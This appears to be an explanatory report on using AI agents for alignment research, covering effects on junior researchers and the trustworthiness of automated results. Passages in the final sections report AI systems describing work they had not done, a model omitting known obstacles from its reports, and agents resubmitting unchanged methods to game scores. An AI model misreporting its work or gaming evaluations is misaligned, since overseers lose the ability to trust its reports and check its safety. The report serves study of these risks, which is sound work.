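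AI systems can be steered towards more novel research methods. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty score on sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the researchers' ideas. In the behavioural audit, the novel method did worse than the ordinary one on sycophancy but much better on power seeking. A funder who wants variety may have to fund attempts that look less promising.

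### Junior posts

Agents do best at the kind of work many newcomers start with. A fellow who spends three months improving a training method against a few benchmarks does much the same job as Chen's agents. At $3,850 for a 40-hour week, an Anthropic fellow costs about $96 an hour, excluding computing costs. This overlap is consistent with the expectation of MATS's interviewees that demand for junior technical staff would fall.

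Agents also compete with newcomers for the attention of senior researchers. Chen's agents wrote 1,601 short papers, which would take one person 20 weeks of full-time work to read at half an hour each. Even if nobody reads them all, someone has to decide which results to believe. A mentor who supervises agents instead of fellows may produce more research this year but train fewer people who can become supervisors later.

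People learn judgement partly by running experiments. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A newcomer who has never been misled by a lucky run may not think to ask an agent to check for one.

Some new work suits newcomers. Chen led a study that built a system of agents, and Baig led one that built a benchmark, both while they were Anthropic fellows. Baig recruited his human judges from MATS and Constellation, a research centre, and some had only six months' experience in AI safety. Newcomers may therefore find more openings in designing tests and collecting careful human judgements than in running routine experiments.

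New entrants may find it harder to prove their ability. If AI agents can produce a competent paper, an applicant's publications are weaker evidence of that ability. Employers may then rely even more on references from researchers they know.

### Can anyone trust automated alignment research?

The case for automating alignment research is that human researchers may be too few and too slow. In a talk, Carlsmith argues that they may be unable to do the work alone if alignment turns out to need a great deal of it in a short time. In an essay written before he joined Anthropic, he suggests automating experimental work first, then using it to test better ways of evaluating work that is harder to check.

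The main criticism from outside the developers comes from UK AISI. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps show that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file in a way that reveals to a model that it is being tested for scheming.

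Combining results creates a further danger. Suppose a misaligned model has a 20% chance of passing each of five safety tests. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all five is

0.2^5 = 0.03%

If the same agent designed all five tests and they share a blind spot, the chance that all five miss a problem could be as high as 20%. A safety report that treated the tests as independent would then understate the risk by a factor of about 600, even if it described every test accurately.

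Scientists in most fields correct such errors over time, because a false theory eventually leads to a failed prediction. But a failed prediction about a dangerous model could itself be catastrophic. Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when copies of one model do most of the research.

AI agents' reports of their own work are not yet reliable. Inc. Russia describes a test in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check, most often because the system described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did the checking, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so the count is rough. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found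 that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of their 1,601 trials. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. The researchers could recognise this because they had fixed the rules and the tests in advance. For research without such tests, Bowkis and colleagues suggest that developers could either train agents on work that people can check and hope that the agents' good habits carry over, or use scalable oversight to help people judge work they can't check on their own. Both approaches are immature, so nobody can yet rely on them to check automated research into other immature methods.
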